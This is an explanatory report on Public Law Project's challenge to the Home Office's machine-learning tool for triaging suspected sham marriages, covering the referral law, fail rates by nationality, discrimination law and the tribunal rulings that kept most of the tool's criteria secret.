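# Public Law Project's challenge to the Home Office sham marriage triage tool

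## How does a couple come to be flagged for a sham marriage investigation?

Since April 2019 the Home Office, the UK government department in charge of immigration, has used a machine-learning tool to pick out couples whose planned marriages might be shams. Public Law Project (PLP), a legal charity, spent more than two years trying to find out how the tool works and whom it flags. On 16 February 2023 it sent the department a formal letter, the first step towards a court case. PLP's announcement, *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*, called the tool "secretive and potentially discriminatory". The tool is one part of a longer procedure that Parliament set up in 2014, and the complaint is hard to understand without the rest of it.

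### From the register office to the Home Office

UK immigration law counts a marriage or civil partnership as a sham only if at least one partner is not a "relevant national", the couple have no genuine relationship, and one or both of them are entering into it to get round immigration controls. The Home Office's *Marriage investigations* (2025), the guidance for enforcement staff current in 2026, defines relevant nationals as British and Irish citizens, people with status under the EU Settlement Scheme (the post-Brexit arrangement for Europeans already living in the UK), and people who applied to the scheme before July 2021 and are still waiting for a decision. Until July 2021, all citizens of European Economic Area (EEA) countries and Switzerland also counted. So when the Home Office built the tool, a Greek or Romanian citizen would normally come into the system only by marrying someone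 who was not a relevant national.

Suppose a British man in Leeds wants to marry a woman who is in the country on a student visa. They give notice at the register office, as couples in England and Wales must before a civil wedding, and then wait 28 days (15 before March 2015). The registrar must refer them to the Home Office, because Part 4 of the Immigration Act 2014 requires a referral whenever one partner is not a relevant national and has limited or no immigration status, or cannot provide evidence of an exemption. If the woman could show that she had permanent settlement or had come on a fiancée visa, the registrar would have no duty to refer them.

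That duty applies however the couple behave at the desk, but their behaviour can trigger a separate one. Under sections 24 and 24A of the Immigration and Asylum Act 1999, a registrar who reasonably suspects a sham must report the suspicion, and can do so at any point from the first contact until just after the ceremony. This "section 24 report" is usually sent with the referral, so the two are easy to confuse. The First-tier Tribunal's *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2023), the first of two rulings against PLP over access to details of the tool, describes the whole process as starting with a "section 24 referral". But the couple from Leeds can be referred to the Home Office without anybody suspecting them of anything.

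### What the tool does with a referral

The referral goes to the Marriage Referral and Assessment Unit (MRAU), the Home Office team that runs triage. For England and Wales, data feeds carry the couple's details and any section 24 report into the automated tool. MRAU staff triage referrals from Scotland and Northern Ireland by hand, using the same risk factors. In both cases the result is either a pass, meaning the Home Office has no present interest in the relationship, or a fail, meaning something about the couple may justify an investigation. The documents that Public Law Project (2021) first described called these outcomes "green" and "red".

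The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) dated the first automated system to March 2015, when the referral scheme began, and the present version to April 2019. The first system applied rules that people had written in advance about which facts should raise a flag. The present version uses machine learning, and the Home Office prepared it through what its equality impact assessment (EIA) calls an "extensive model training exercise" in 2018-19. The EIA is the internal document on how the tool affects protected groups. The Bureau reported that the training data were marriage referrals from a three-year period, but did not specify the years.

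Training means giving a program many old cases and their outcomes so that it can find the combinations of facts that tended to go with each outcome. The outcomes are the weak point, because no one has a list of which past marriages really were shams. The Home Office has only a record of what its officials concluded, and a model trained on that record will learn their mistakes along with their sound judgments.

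According to an article published by the Legal Action Group, the Home Office told PLP in response to a freedom of information request that the tool is a random forest classifier. A random forest is made up of decision trees, each of which is a chain of yes-or-no questions. In an invented example, the first question might be whether the partners' ages differ by more than 3,000 days. If so, the next question is whether the couple have taken more than two flights together. If not, it is whether the registrar noticed anything odd. Each path ends in the outcome that was most common among the past couples who followed it.

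A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in the cases used to build it. The standard remedy is to build hundreds of trees, each from a different random sample of the old cases and with a random choice of criteria available at each question. Each tree then classifies a new couple, and the results are counted as votes. If 320 out of 500 trees end at "fail", a simple majority rule fails the couple, though the builders can set the threshold above or below half.

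That structure helps explain a passage in the EIA, quoted in the Upper Tribunal's *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024). According to the passage, the model combines "the predictive power of all the features", and a larger value on one criterion does not necessarily push a couple towards either result. For example, a 15-year age gap might count heavily against partners who have never flown together but hardly at all against partners who have taken a dozen trips together. Combining criteria can catch patterns that a simple checklist would miss, but it also means that there may be no single fact that explains why a couple failed.

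The tool began with eight criteria, a number that the Home Office later cut to six. Three of the original eight are public:

- **The registrar's observation of unusual behaviour.** This comes from the section 24 form. The EIA ranks the couple's interactions among the most powerful predictors, on the ground that registrars meet large numbers of couples and can tell when something is off.
- **Shared travel events.** Many flights together suggest a stronger relationship.
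- **The age difference between the partners.** The model takes the gap in days and does not use either person's age.

Each criterion has an obvious rationale but can mislead. A genuine couple with little money may have no flights to show. Registrars' judgments vary, and Reuben Binns, an Oxford computer scientist who gave written evidence for PLP to the First-tier Tribunal, warned that registrars might unknowingly treat culturally specific behaviour as suspicious. The Home Office conceded to the Information Commissioner, the freedom of information regulator, that the age gap criterion had the potential for "some indirect discrimination based on age". It said that no other criterion relates to a characteristic protected by equality law.

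A second, longer list appears in the Home Office's published *Marriage and civil partnership referral and investigation scheme* (2025), statutory guidance to which its staff must have regard. It gives examples of what the Home Office's "risk profiles" may include: overstaying a visa, illegal entry, a criminal conviction, past use of deception or forged documents, an outstanding application based on a different spouse, and a record that one of the partners is dead. The Home Office draws these profiles from recent section 24 reports, enforcement cases and refused applications. The guidance does not explain how they relate to the tool's own criteria, so the list is a poor substitute for the five missing criteria. The guidance bars the use of nationality, or any other protected characteristic, in the profiles unless a minister has specifically authorised it.

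### From a fail to a decision on the wedding

A fail should not start an investigation by itself. Section 48 of the 2014 Act allows an investigation only if at least one partner is not exempt from the scheme and the Home Office has reasonable grounds to suspect a sham. Under its statutory guidance, a trained official must weigh everything known about the couple before deciding whether those grounds exist, and the automated tool may not make that decision directly. Even if they do exist, the official can decide not to investigate, for instance because investigators are short of time.

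The department's other guidance has moved in the same direction. The December 2021 version, which the Upper Tribunal quotes, told staff that a couple's notice period "will be extended" after a fail. The version current in 2026 says it "may be extended", after "additional scrutiny from a decision maker". One of the points in dispute in 2023 was whether an official had looked at every failed case in the tool's early years.

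The Home Office must tell the couple within the original 28 days whether it will investigate. If it will, the notice period grows to 70 days, and the Leeds couple's wedding moves back by at least six weeks. Maxwell reports in *The Home Office Laboratory* that in a 12-month period across 2019 and 2020 there were 16,600 notifications of marriages involving a non-European national and 1,299 investigations, or about 8%.

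The letter announcing the investigation sets out what the couple have to do. Usually they must attend an interview, and they may have to supply documents or photographs. Officers can interview them at home, at a Home Office building, by phone or by video, and see each partner alone where possible. They ask how the relationship began, who lives where, what the wedding arrangements are and what the couple plan to do afterwards. The couple get at least three working days' written notice unless they agree to less, and each may bring a lawyer and an interpreter. Refusing to answer a question can count as a failure to comply.

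By day 70 the Home Office must decide whether both partners have complied with the investigation, and permission to marry depends on that decision alone. If both have complied, the registrar can let the wedding go ahead, provided there is no other legal obstacle. If either has failed to comply without a reasonable excuse, the couple cannot marry on that notice, but they may give notice again and restart the process. Reasonable excuses include compelling compassionate reasons and administrative failures by the Home Office.

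Deciding whether the marriage is a sham is a separate step, with different consequences. The investigating officer decides this during or after the investigation, on the balance of probabilities, and the burden of proof lies with the Home Office. A couple who turn up, answer everything and hand over their papers can therefore marry even if the officer thinks the relationship is fake, as the borders inspectorate's *Sham Marriage report* explained when the scheme was new. However, the Home Office can refuse or cancel permission to stay, and may seek to remove the partner from the country.

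Passing the triage does not prove that a couple's relationship is genuine. The Home Office can examine the relationship again when one partner later applies to stay in the UK on the basis of the marriage.

The scheme was still running in 2026. In *Sham Marriage*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, Home Office minister Norris (2026) described a new national model for coordinating enforcement and promised better referral processes, but did not mention the triage tool.

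### The law that the dispute turns on

Genuine couples who fail triage face a delayed wedding and an intrusive interview. PLP complains that this burden falls unevenly, because couples with a partner of certain nationalities fail more often. Equality law has separate tests for the different ways this disparity could arise.

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as nationality. Binns told the First-tier Tribunal that one can look for it in an algorithm by checking whether any input is a protected characteristic or a close stand-in for one, as attendance at a girls' school is for sex. The Home Office says that nationality is not an input. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. A model can do this whenever its inputs correlate with that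 characteristic, even if none of them is the characteristic itself or a close stand-in for it.

Such a disadvantage is lawful if the organisation responsible can show objective justification, meaning that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Few people would dispute that preventing sham marriages is a legitimate aim. Proportionality is harder to judge because it depends on whether different criteria could achieve that aim with less harm to the affected group. Binns argued that outsiders cannot answer that question without knowing the current criteria.

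Public bodies must also comply with the public sector equality duty (PSED) under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. It requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups, according to the government's summary in the *Annex 1 Rwanda Bill EIA*, an assessment for an unrelated immigration law. The duty governs how a body makes its decisions rather than the result, so the Home Office could breach it by failing to examine the tool's effects properly, even if those effects were justified. The tool's own EIA was meant to show that the department had complied.

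Claimants usually enforce these duties against a government department through judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether the tool is good policy. Before issuing a claim, a claimant normally sends a pre-action letter that sets out the alleged breaches and invites a reply, as PLP did in February 2023. About two weeks earlier, the First-tier Tribunal had rejected PLP's appeal for the criteria and named judicial review as another way to pursue the discrimination complaint.

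## Does the tool flag some nationalities more often, and is that discrimination?

The Home Office's own figures show that couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner failed triage at least twice as often as couples with an Indian partner. Whether that is unlawful depends largely on how many of the couples who failed were genuine, which the evidence PLP obtained does not show.

### The graph in the equality assessment

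Almost everything outsiders know about nationality and the tool comes from one graph in the EIA, which the Home Office released with redactions in December 2020. Public Law Project's *Sham marriages and algorithmic decision making in the Home Office* (2021) made the pattern public the following February, without percentages. Joseph Tomlinson, a professor of public law at York and formerly PLP's research director, later described the graph in written evidence, which appears in the First-tier Tribunal's *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023). He read it like this:

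| Nationality of one partner | Marriages triaged | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Albanian | over about 1,250 | 20–25% |
| Romanian | over about 1,250 | 20–25% |
| Bulgarian | under 500 | 20–25% |
| Greek | under 500 | 20–25% |
| Pakistani | over about 1,250 | about 15% |
| Indian | over about 1,250 | about 10% |

These values are read from a chart that Tomlinson called "incompletely labelled". No other country on it has a label, and he gives no dates for the marriages. PLP's barrister told the tribunal that the underlying figures would be highly informative, particularly because the chart was so poor.

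Chance cannot explain the gap between 10% and 20% in the bigger groups, because the usual margin of error with 1,250 couples is only about two percentage points either side. The Greek and Bulgarian rates are less certain. The margin for Greek couples would be about four points if there were 400 of them and about eight if there were only 100.

Tomlinson also compared the fail rates with official statistics on how many people of each nationality live in the UK. He suggested that if the Home Office treated all nationalities consistently, each might fail "at a rate proportionate to the number of non-British migrants". But a larger population would not by itself raise a nationality's fail rate. If ten times as many Romanians as Greeks lived in the UK, and couples from both groups were alike in every way that matters to the tool, there would be roughly ten times as many Romanian fails, but the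 two fail rates would be the same. Population figures also don't show how many people of each nationality marry, or how many of those marriages registrars must refer.

Tomlinson acknowledged that the statistics did not directly address the issue and said they were the best Public Law Project (PLP) could find. PLP still repeated in its 2023 announcement that the fail rates were "inconsistent with their contribution to migration in the UK". Tomlinson's other comparison is much better. Romanian, Albanian, Pakistani and Indian nationals went through the tool in similar numbers, but Romanians and Albanians failed considerably more often.

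### Which couples the graph covers

With few exceptions, the Greeks, Bulgarians and Romanians in the graph must have been marrying someone from outside the EEA and Switzerland, because EEA citizens were still relevant nationals when the Home Office drew it up. Albania is not in the EEA, so an Albanian could be the partner who triggered the referral. Public Law Project's *Written evidence (NTL0046)*, which the charity sent to a House of Lords committee in September 2021, refers to "couples of Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian, and Albanian nationality", which could be misread as meaning that a Greek couple was two Greeks.

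This makes the graph harder to interpret. A high fail rate for Greeks might have more to do with their partners, for example if visa restrictions had kept the couples from travelling together. The groups may also overlap. If the Home Office counted each couple under both nationalities, a failed couple made up of an Albanian man and a Romanian woman would raise two of the four high rates. Anyone with the underlying data could check this quickly by listing the pairs of nationalities.

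It is also plausible that sham marriages really were more common among these couples, because EEA citizens had a right to live in the UK and marrying one could help a partner who had no such right. But this idea was also a popular stereotype. Narita's 2024 doctoral thesis, *The Digital Hostile Environment*, discusses a television programme that portrayed white European women as selling their status, mainly to South Asian men. In 2014, a registrar told MPs about a "very vulnerable" young Polish woman who was due to marry a Pakistani man. Officials who expected this pattern may have looked harder for it, and so found more of it.

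The rules changed in July 2021 and some EEA citizens can now trigger a referral themselves, so the graph covers a different mix of couples from the one the tool processes today.

### Does the tool use nationality?

Accounts of the EIA differ on whether the tool uses nationality. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination* reports that, according to the EIA, triage uses nationality data but nationality alone does not determine the outcome. Tomlinson and Binns, PLP's other witness, both understood the EIA to say that nationality is not an input. The Home Office also told PLP that nationality is not an input in response to freedom of information requests, and Narita dates one such assurance to April 2022.

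Each account could be true of a different step. Officials need to know each partner's nationality to tell whether the referral scheme applies, and they also needed it to draw the graph. The model could still sort couples without using nationality. This is the most likely reading, since PLP's own witnesses accepted that the EIA says so, but outsiders cannot verify it while some of the criteria remain secret.

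The Home Office once considered using nationality. In 2016 the borders inspectorate recommended that it seek a minister's authority to add certain nationalities to the earlier triage system. According to Narita, the department replied that it was analysing which nationality groups "abuse the marriage route most frequently" and would ask for ministerial agreement if necessary. Public Law Project found no public sign that it ever asked.

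### How bias could enter anyway

Removing nationality from the inputs does not remove its influence on the results. Binns described five ways bias could enter, two of which begin at the register office. If registrars are more willing to report suspicions about some nationalities, the training data will contain an unrepresentative selection of cases, and the model may work less well for the affected groups. Registrars' observations are also one of the criteria, so their prejudices can affect the result directly. According to Narita, one registrar told MPs in 2014 about relying partly on "gut instinct" and admitted that "it is not scientific".

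Past investigations may be a bigger problem, because they supply the outcomes the model learns from. Binns imagined officials who wrongly believe that couples with a ten-year age gap are much more likely to be shams than couples with a five-year gap. The officials investigate the ten-year couples more rigorously and therefore find more shams among them, so their records appear to confirm the belief. An unfounded suspicion of one nationality could reach the model in the same way, even if nationality is not one of its inputs.

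A 2019 quality review of the model had warned the Home Office of this. The review, which Narita quotes, called the reliability of the historical data "one of the most significant assumptions" and defined this as freedom from bias and systematic error. The reviewers rated the model "amber-green" and found inconsistencies between its written description and how the Home Office had implemented it. The Legal Action Group article reports that the department later told PLP that bias in the training data was still a concern.

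Even with perfectly fair records, a model could be less accurate for minorities. Developers usually train a model to be right as often as possible across all couples, which favours patterns that hold for the majority. Suppose a large age gap is a sign of a sham in most communities, but in one small community it is normal and even suggests a genuine marriage. The model with the best overall score may then keep misclassifying couples from that community. Binns observed that the Home Office might fix this by taking nationality into account and building a separate model for the minority, but the Home Office says it does not do this.

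A criterion could also be a real sign of sham marriages and, for unrelated reasons, be more common among couples of one nationality. Shared travel is a plausible example. Narita points out that some communities disapprove of couples travelling together before marriage, and a partner who needs visas may be unable to go. The age gap is a less clear example. Mia Leslie of PLP told Narita in 2023 that the charity did not see how age or shared travel correlated with nationality, yet in the same answer she described the flagged nationalities as known for bigger age gaps.

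The Home Office's own explanation is closest to this one. It wrote in the EIA that the combination of criteria behind these results was "more likely to be present" when one partner had one of the four nationalities. That explains how the tool produced the disparity, but not whether the marriages were shams. Binns could not say which biases affected the results, or how strongly, and he accepted that real differences in sham marriage rates could also have contributed.

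### Is it discrimination?

The Home Office told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that "our triage system is not indirectly biased". In its equality impact assessment, it conceded that some nationalities were more likely to fail triage, but called this "a record of those nationalities involved" and not, in itself, indirect discrimination.

This is partly right, since unequal fail rates are lawful if the Home Office can justify them, but calling them a record does not justify them. Someone challenging the tool would not have to work out which of Binns's routes was responsible. In *Essop v Home Office*, a case about a test the department set its own staff, the Supreme Court rejected an employment tribunal's requirement that each claimant establish why they had failed, as a note by the law firm BTO (2017) explains. If the same reasoning applies here, the disparity is enough to make the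 Home Office produce its justification. Binns knew of no justification, and the First-tier Tribunal accepted, in a case about access to information, that there would be "some indirect discrimination".

The department did offer a justification for age, arguing in the EIA that sham marriages often involve an age gap of five years or more, so a higher fail rate among couples with such a gap was acceptable. A similar justification for nationality would require evidence that sham marriages are more common among couples with, say, a Romanian partner. Public Law Project argued that the only evidence of this was the tool's own results, which cannot be used to justify the tool.

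### Why fail rates cannot settle it

An invented example shows what is missing. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 couples. The tool fails 22% of couples in group A and 10% in group B, and it catches every sham marriage. Group B contains 50 shams, or 5%. The sham rate in group A could be higher, at 11%, or the same, at 5%.

| Group and sham rate | Fails | Shams | Share of fails that are shams | Genuine couples who fail |
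|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if 11% are shams | 220 | 110 | 50% | 110 of 890 (12.4%) |
| A, if 5% are shams | 220 | 50 | 23% | 170 of 950 (17.9%) |
| B, with 5% shams | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50 of 950 (5.3%) |

A graph of fail rates would look the same either way. If the sham rate in group A is 5%, the tool is worse at judging those couples, and it is hard to see how the Home Office could defend the difference. If the rate is 11%, a fail is equally reliable in both groups, and the department has a much better case. Even then, a genuine couple in group A is more than twice as likely to fail as a genuine couple in group B.

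That second result is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the proportion of couples who are shams and *v* the proportion of fails that are shams. If every sham fails, the proportion of genuine couples who fail is

*p*(1 − *v*) / *v*(1 − *p*).

When *v* is the same for two groups and the tool wrongly flags any couples at all, the group with the higher *p* will always have more of its genuine couples flagged. The Home Office could therefore be right that a fail meant the same thing for every nationality, even if PLP was also right that genuine couples of some nationalities were more likely to be flagged. A court would still have to decide whether the benefit of catching more sham marriages justified that burden, and whether different criteria could reduce it.

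To tell the possibilities apart, the Home Office would need to count, for each nationality, how many of the couples who failed turned out to be shams, and how many of those who passed were shams too. It could find out by investigating a random sample of couples who passed alongside some who failed, without telling the investigators which was which. Investigators could still be prejudiced without knowing the tool's result, so the department would have to check their judgments too.

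PLP asked for the data behind the graph. The Home Office said its only review of nationalities was the one copied into the EIA. The First-tier Tribunal thought preparatory material might well exist but ruled that PLP's original request did not cover it.

### What happened to the couples

Some outcome figures exist, but they are not broken down by nationality. According to openDemocracy's *Thousands of couples face ‘humiliating’ Home Office sham marriage checks*, registrars referred 107,432 cases between 2016 and 2022. The Home Office dropped about 92,000 within the 28-day notice period and extended about 15,000 for investigation. It found 1,319 sham marriages, or 1.2% of referrals and about 9% of the extended cases.

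More than three of those seven years came before the present tool, so the figures do not measure its accuracy. Nor are they evidence that it caused a surge in investigations. About 14% of referrals led to an extension over the whole period, compared with about 8% in the 12 months across 2019 and 2020. The other 91% of extended cases may include shams that officers suspected but could not prove. The Home Office also detained 2,400 of the people it investigated on suspicion of immigration offences. After a referral, 2,211 people were deported, more than the number of sham marriages. openDemocracy took this to suggest that many had committed other immigration offences.

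Still, if the true success rate is anywhere near 9%, the EIA graph becomes more troubling. Suppose that 9% of fails were shams in both of the invented groups. Group A would then have about 20 shams among its 220 fails. About 20% of genuine couples in group A would fail, compared with about 9% in group B. When most fails are mistakes, the overall fail rate is almost the same as the fail rate for genuine couples, so a higher sham rate can explain very little of the gap. The Home Office's best answer would be that its success rate was much higher for the nationalities that failed most often, but only a breakdown by nationality could show this.

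openDemocracy reports that PLP later found marriages with an Albanian partner were almost twice as likely to lead to an investigation as those with a Bangladeshi partner, the next highest nationality. This counts investigations, not fails, so the officials who decide which cases to pursue may have widened or narrowed the gap. The ranking also differs from the one in the EIA, where Greeks, Bulgarians and Romanians were at the top along with Albanians.

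The change in the status of EEA citizens may be one reason, and changes to the procedure may be another. By early 2023 the Home Office had cut the number of criteria, and it said officials had manually reviewed every fail since at least the end of 2021. According to the Legal Action Group article, it did not tell PLP when or why it had changed the criteria. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, still lists the red-or-green flagging of marriages among the AI systems on trial or in use in the immigration system.

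## Why could Public Law Project not obtain the full list of criteria?

The Information Commissioner and two tribunals accepted the Home Office's argument that people arranging sham marriages would use the list to avoid detection. Nobody showed them an example of this happening, and the Upper Tribunal held that the decision could stand without one.

### From the request to the last appeal

On 27 November 2020 Public Law Project (PLP) sent the Home Office a freedom of information request, which the First-tier Tribunal sets out in full. PLP asked whether the Marriage Referral and Assessment Unit still used a triage model and whether the model used nationality. It also asked for any equality or data protection assessments and the internal guidance on handling referrals. On 17 December the Home Office confirmed that it used a model and released the 15-page equality impact assessment (EIA), but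 it blacked out the list of eight criteria on page 6.

The redaction was inconsistent, because the next page discussed two of the hidden criteria, shared travel and the age gap. In January 2021 PLP asked for an internal review, in which a public body reconsiders its own reply. After more than five months and several reminders, the Home Office said it stood by its decision.

PLP complained to the Information Commissioner in September 2021, and he sided with the Home Office in July 2022. PLP then appealed to the First-tier Tribunal. During the appeal, the Home Office agreed to unredact two of the eight criteria on the list, shared travel and the age gap. The EIA had already mentioned a third, the registrar's observations, so the other five remained secret.

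The First-tier Tribunal heard the case by video on 6 January 2023 and dismissed it on 1 February. It gave PLP permission to appeal, but Judge Zachary Citron of the Upper Tribunal dismissed the appeal on 28 February 2024 ([2024] UKUT 71 (AAC)). Both tribunals saw the secret criteria, but PLP and its witnesses could not see them.

PLP may have tried to take the case to the Court of Appeal. The regulator's entry for the case, the ICO's *Home Office* (2022), ends with the Upper Tribunal's case number and the words "PTA refused", where PTA stands for permission to appeal. PLP already had permission to appeal to the Upper Tribunal, so the note probably means that the Upper Tribunal refused it permission to appeal further. There is no sign that the Court of Appeal ruled on the case.

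By the time of the last ruling, the list was partly out of date because the Home Office had reduced the number of criteria, but the case was still about the document it had released in 2020.

### Would people game the tool?

The Home Office withheld the full list under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000. This section allows a public body to withhold information if releasing it would be likely to harm crime prevention or immigration control, and if the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosure. For harm to be "likely", the courts require "a very significant and weighty chance" of real harm, which need not be more than 50%.

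The Home Office said that couples who knew the criteria would change their behaviour to avoid meeting them. It also said that organised criminals, who coerce vulnerable people into sham marriages, could sell advice based on the list. The department gave the Commissioner further reasons, which he said he could not publish without revealing the information he was protecting.

PLP replied that knowing the criteria would be of little use without the weightings, which it had not asked for, because the tool weighs all the criteria together. A couple who learned that shared flights count could take two weekend trips abroad, but they would not know whether two were enough or whether some other fact about them mattered more. Joseph Tomlinson, one of PLP's two expert witnesses, cited research by Cofone and Strandburg, who argue that gaming an algorithm effectively requires fairly extensive information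 about both its criteria and how it combines them.

This shows that gaming would be unreliable, but not that it would be useless. A sham couple who took the trips might still improve their chances, and an organiser who sent many couples through the system could see which kinds of couple the Home Office investigated.

PLP also argued that people cannot game a criterion based on something they cannot change. Tomlinson gave race, sex, disability and nationality as general examples. This argument works for a couple acting alone, but less well for a criminal group that decides who marries whom. No client can change their age, but an organiser with ten clients can pair those closest in age. The Upper Tribunal similarly said that criminal networks could arrange for people who met fewer of the criteria to marry.

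Finally, PLP argued that three criteria were already public and that the Home Office had not suggested this did any damage. The First-tier Tribunal answered that publishing some criteria did not oblige the department to publish them all, because people could piece together separate bits of information. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether publishing the three criteria did any harm. Successful evasion is hard to detect, so a lack of known cases proves little. The Home Office could still have looked for signs of it, for example by checking whether referred couples had more shared flights after the EIA came out, although the pandemic would have made the comparison difficult.

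Tomlinson wanted the First-tier Tribunal to assess separately whether people could game each criterion and how likely they were to try. The tribunal said that it had considered the criteria and that disclosure would be harmful, but its published reasons contain no such analysis. It also did not say in those reasons whether it had considered releasing one or two more criteria.

### Why the appeal failed without evidence of past evasion

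The Upper Tribunal could overturn the decision only if the First-tier Tribunal had made an error of law. PLP argued that it had, because the First-tier Tribunal had no evidence that people had evaded a comparable system after learning its criteria, or that anyone had exploited the three criteria already released.

Judge Citron of the Upper Tribunal disagreed. He treated the likely effect of releasing the list as a matter of judgement, not of "tangible" fact. The government had built the system to catch dishonest people. If they learned how it assessed them, they would predictably use that knowledge to get round it, making it less effective. He held that a tribunal could rationally accept this reasoning without past examples, given the unchallenged evidence that organised criminals were involved in sham marriages.

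He also accepted that "more, or better, evidence might have been provided". His ruling therefore establishes only that the First-tier Tribunal was entitled to think that publishing the criteria would help criminals, not that it would.

PLP had more trouble with its own evidence. Tomlinson and Reuben Binns, its other expert, had warned against broad assumptions about gaming. The judge gave several reasons for finding their evidence of limited help:

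- They did not know what the secret criteria were.
- They were not experts on sham marriages or the people who organise them.
- They discussed automated systems in general, and did not reach firm conclusions about this one.
- They concentrated on people changing their behaviour, and said less about people lying or gangs choosing who would marry.

The last of these criticisms is fair. It is harder to fault the experts for not having seen the criteria, since the purpose of the case was to obtain them. Anyone who challenges this kind of secrecy will have to call experts who can speak only in general terms, while the department can explain its concerns to the regulator in private.

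PLP argued that the tribunal should have accepted the two professors' evidence because the Commissioner had never cross-examined them. It relied on *Griffiths v TUI*, in which the Supreme Court upheld the general rule that a party must challenge a witness whose evidence it wants the court to reject. Judge Citron thought that applying the rule here would be too rigid. The professors had given their opinion on how the tribunal should make its decision, and both sides already knew that the Commissioner disagreed.

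PLP had attacked a sentence in the earlier ruling as improper deference. In it, the First-tier Tribunal wrote that the Home Office was "best placed to assess" the harm, and that Parliament had intended this. Read literally, that leaves little for a tribunal to decide. The judge also read this sentence generously, taking it to mean only that the tribunal had given weight to the department's expertise.

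### How the request for the nationality data got lost

In its request for an internal review, PLP also asked for the data behind the EIA's graph of fail rates by nationality, because the EIA referred to "a review of the nationalities involved". The Home Office said it had nothing more to give. PLP told the Commissioner that it did not believe this, but his July 2022 decision did not address the point.

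The Commissioner later apologised for the oversight. He asked the First-tier Tribunal to issue a corrected decision saying that the Home Office held no further information, since he had no reason to doubt its word. The tribunal refused because it regarded asking for the underlying data as a new request outside the appeal.

The Upper Tribunal reached the same result for a different reason. PLP had included the data in its complaint, so the Commissioner should have made a decision about it, which PLP could then have appealed. He did not, so neither tribunal had a decision on the data to review. PLP lost this part of the case because of the Commissioner's mistake, and no one ruled on whether the Home Office had to hand over the data.

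Judge Citron suggested that PLP might have been able to seek judicial review of the Commissioner's failure. The First-tier Tribunal had told the parties to try to settle the matter between themselves. The simplest course would have been for PLP to ask explicitly for the spreadsheet behind the graph in a new request, although the Home Office could have refused that too.

### What "some indirect discrimination" meant

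Although PLP lost, the First-tier Tribunal accepted that there "will be some indirect discrimination", for the reasons PLP had given. Two weeks later, PLP quoted these words at the top of its announcement of legal action.

What the tribunal said about the tool's effects carries less weight than it appears to, because the tribunal was deciding whether the public could see a document, not whether the tool was lawful. PLP's opponent was the Information Commissioner. The Home Office was not a party, so it did not defend the tool's effects at the hearing. The tribunal also did not decide whether those effects were justified, and without that decision nobody can say whether the tool discriminated unlawfully.

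Elsewhere in the ruling, the tribunal went further and said PLP had been able to "legally demonstrate" indirect discrimination without the criteria. But PLP's barrister had argued only that there was a prima facie case, meaning one that calls for an answer, and Tomlinson had said the evidence was too limited for firm conclusions.

The announcement also says the tribunal agreed that there was "potential bias" in the system. The ruling says only that the request focused on potential bias and that all parties accepted this. The more natural reading is that everyone agreed on what PLP was asking about.

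The tribunal also held that publishing the criteria was unlikely to help anyone understand any discrimination, because it could equally arise when registrars refer couples to the Home Office. The tribunal's reasoning is poor, because information about one of two possible sources of bias is still useful. Binns had explained that, even without weightings, outsiders could use a list of the criteria and other data to check whether each criterion was more common among certain nationalities. In its grounds of appeal, PLP called this paragraph of the ruling "incoherent".

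PLP also argued that the Home Office should apply the same principle to nationality as it had to age. The department had released the age gap criterion because it thought the public should be able to see how it justified any discrimination by age. The Home Office replied that none of the other criteria used a protected characteristic. But that does not rule out indirect discrimination, and outsiders needed the list to check for it. The Upper Tribunal did not decide who was right. It held that the First-tier Tribunal could take the discrimination into account and still decide in favour of secrecy.

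### Other ways to get the information

The First-tier Tribunal thought secrecy mattered less because people had other options. It pointed to judicial review and to data protection law, under which individuals can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The tribunal admitted that this might not help an organisation such as PLP, but gave the limitation little weight.

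PLP replied on appeal that the right was of little use even to the couples, because the exemptions for crime and immigration in the Data Protection Act 2018 "effectively excluded" it here. A couple who asked why they had failed triage could therefore face much the same objection as PLP had.

The Upper Tribunal partly agreed with PLP, which was right that one of the supposed alternatives might not work. Judge Citron said that the First-tier Tribunal's ruling was "far from fully explained" on this point and should have dealt with the exemptions. PLP still lost because he did not think this changed the outcome. The First-tier Tribunal had already concluded, before it turned to the alternatives, that the harm from disclosure outweighed the benefit.

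### What should the Home Office publish now?

People can only make a freedom of information request if they know what to ask for. In its 2021 evidence to the House of Lords committee, Public Law Project (PLP) suggested a public register of high-risk automated systems, with an adequate explanation of how each one works. The government has since created something similar, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), under which public bodies fill in a standard form about each of their algorithmic tools and the government publishes it online. The standard became mandatory for central government departments on 6 February 2024, three weeks before PLP lost its final appeal.

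The triage tool appears to be well within the scope of the UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The *ATRS Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) names the Home Office among the first departments that must comply. It covers any tool in use that has a significant influence on decisions affecting the public, including one with a "triaging or scoring function within a wider process". The requirement therefore applies even when an official makes the final decision.

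Yet in late 2026, none of about 150 recent records in the UK government's online collection, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, matched the tool. The Home Office may still be following the rules. Departments can meet their commitment by showing how they plan to publish a record, according to the government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, and the Home Office may have a plan that it has not made public.

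The risk of gaming would not normally justify leaving the tool out of the ATRS. The ATRS exemptions follow those in the Freedom of Information Act, so the Home Office could withhold the five criteria on the grounds that succeeded against PLP. But under government policy, departments should usually deal with such risks by publishing less detail, and should publish nothing only in rare cases, such as when they cannot even confirm that a tool exists. The Home Office confirmed in 2020 that this tool exists.

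Other departments' records show that this can be done. The UK government collection includes a record for a tool that assesses the risk of fraud in advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, where the danger of gaming is just as obvious. The Home Office also has a record for CARS(V), which sorts visitor visa applications by their likely complexity, using what applicants declare about themselves. A similar record for the triage tool might explain the training data and the role of officials without naming any secret criteria. Couples would then have an official description of the system that could delay their wedding, although PLP would still not have the full list.

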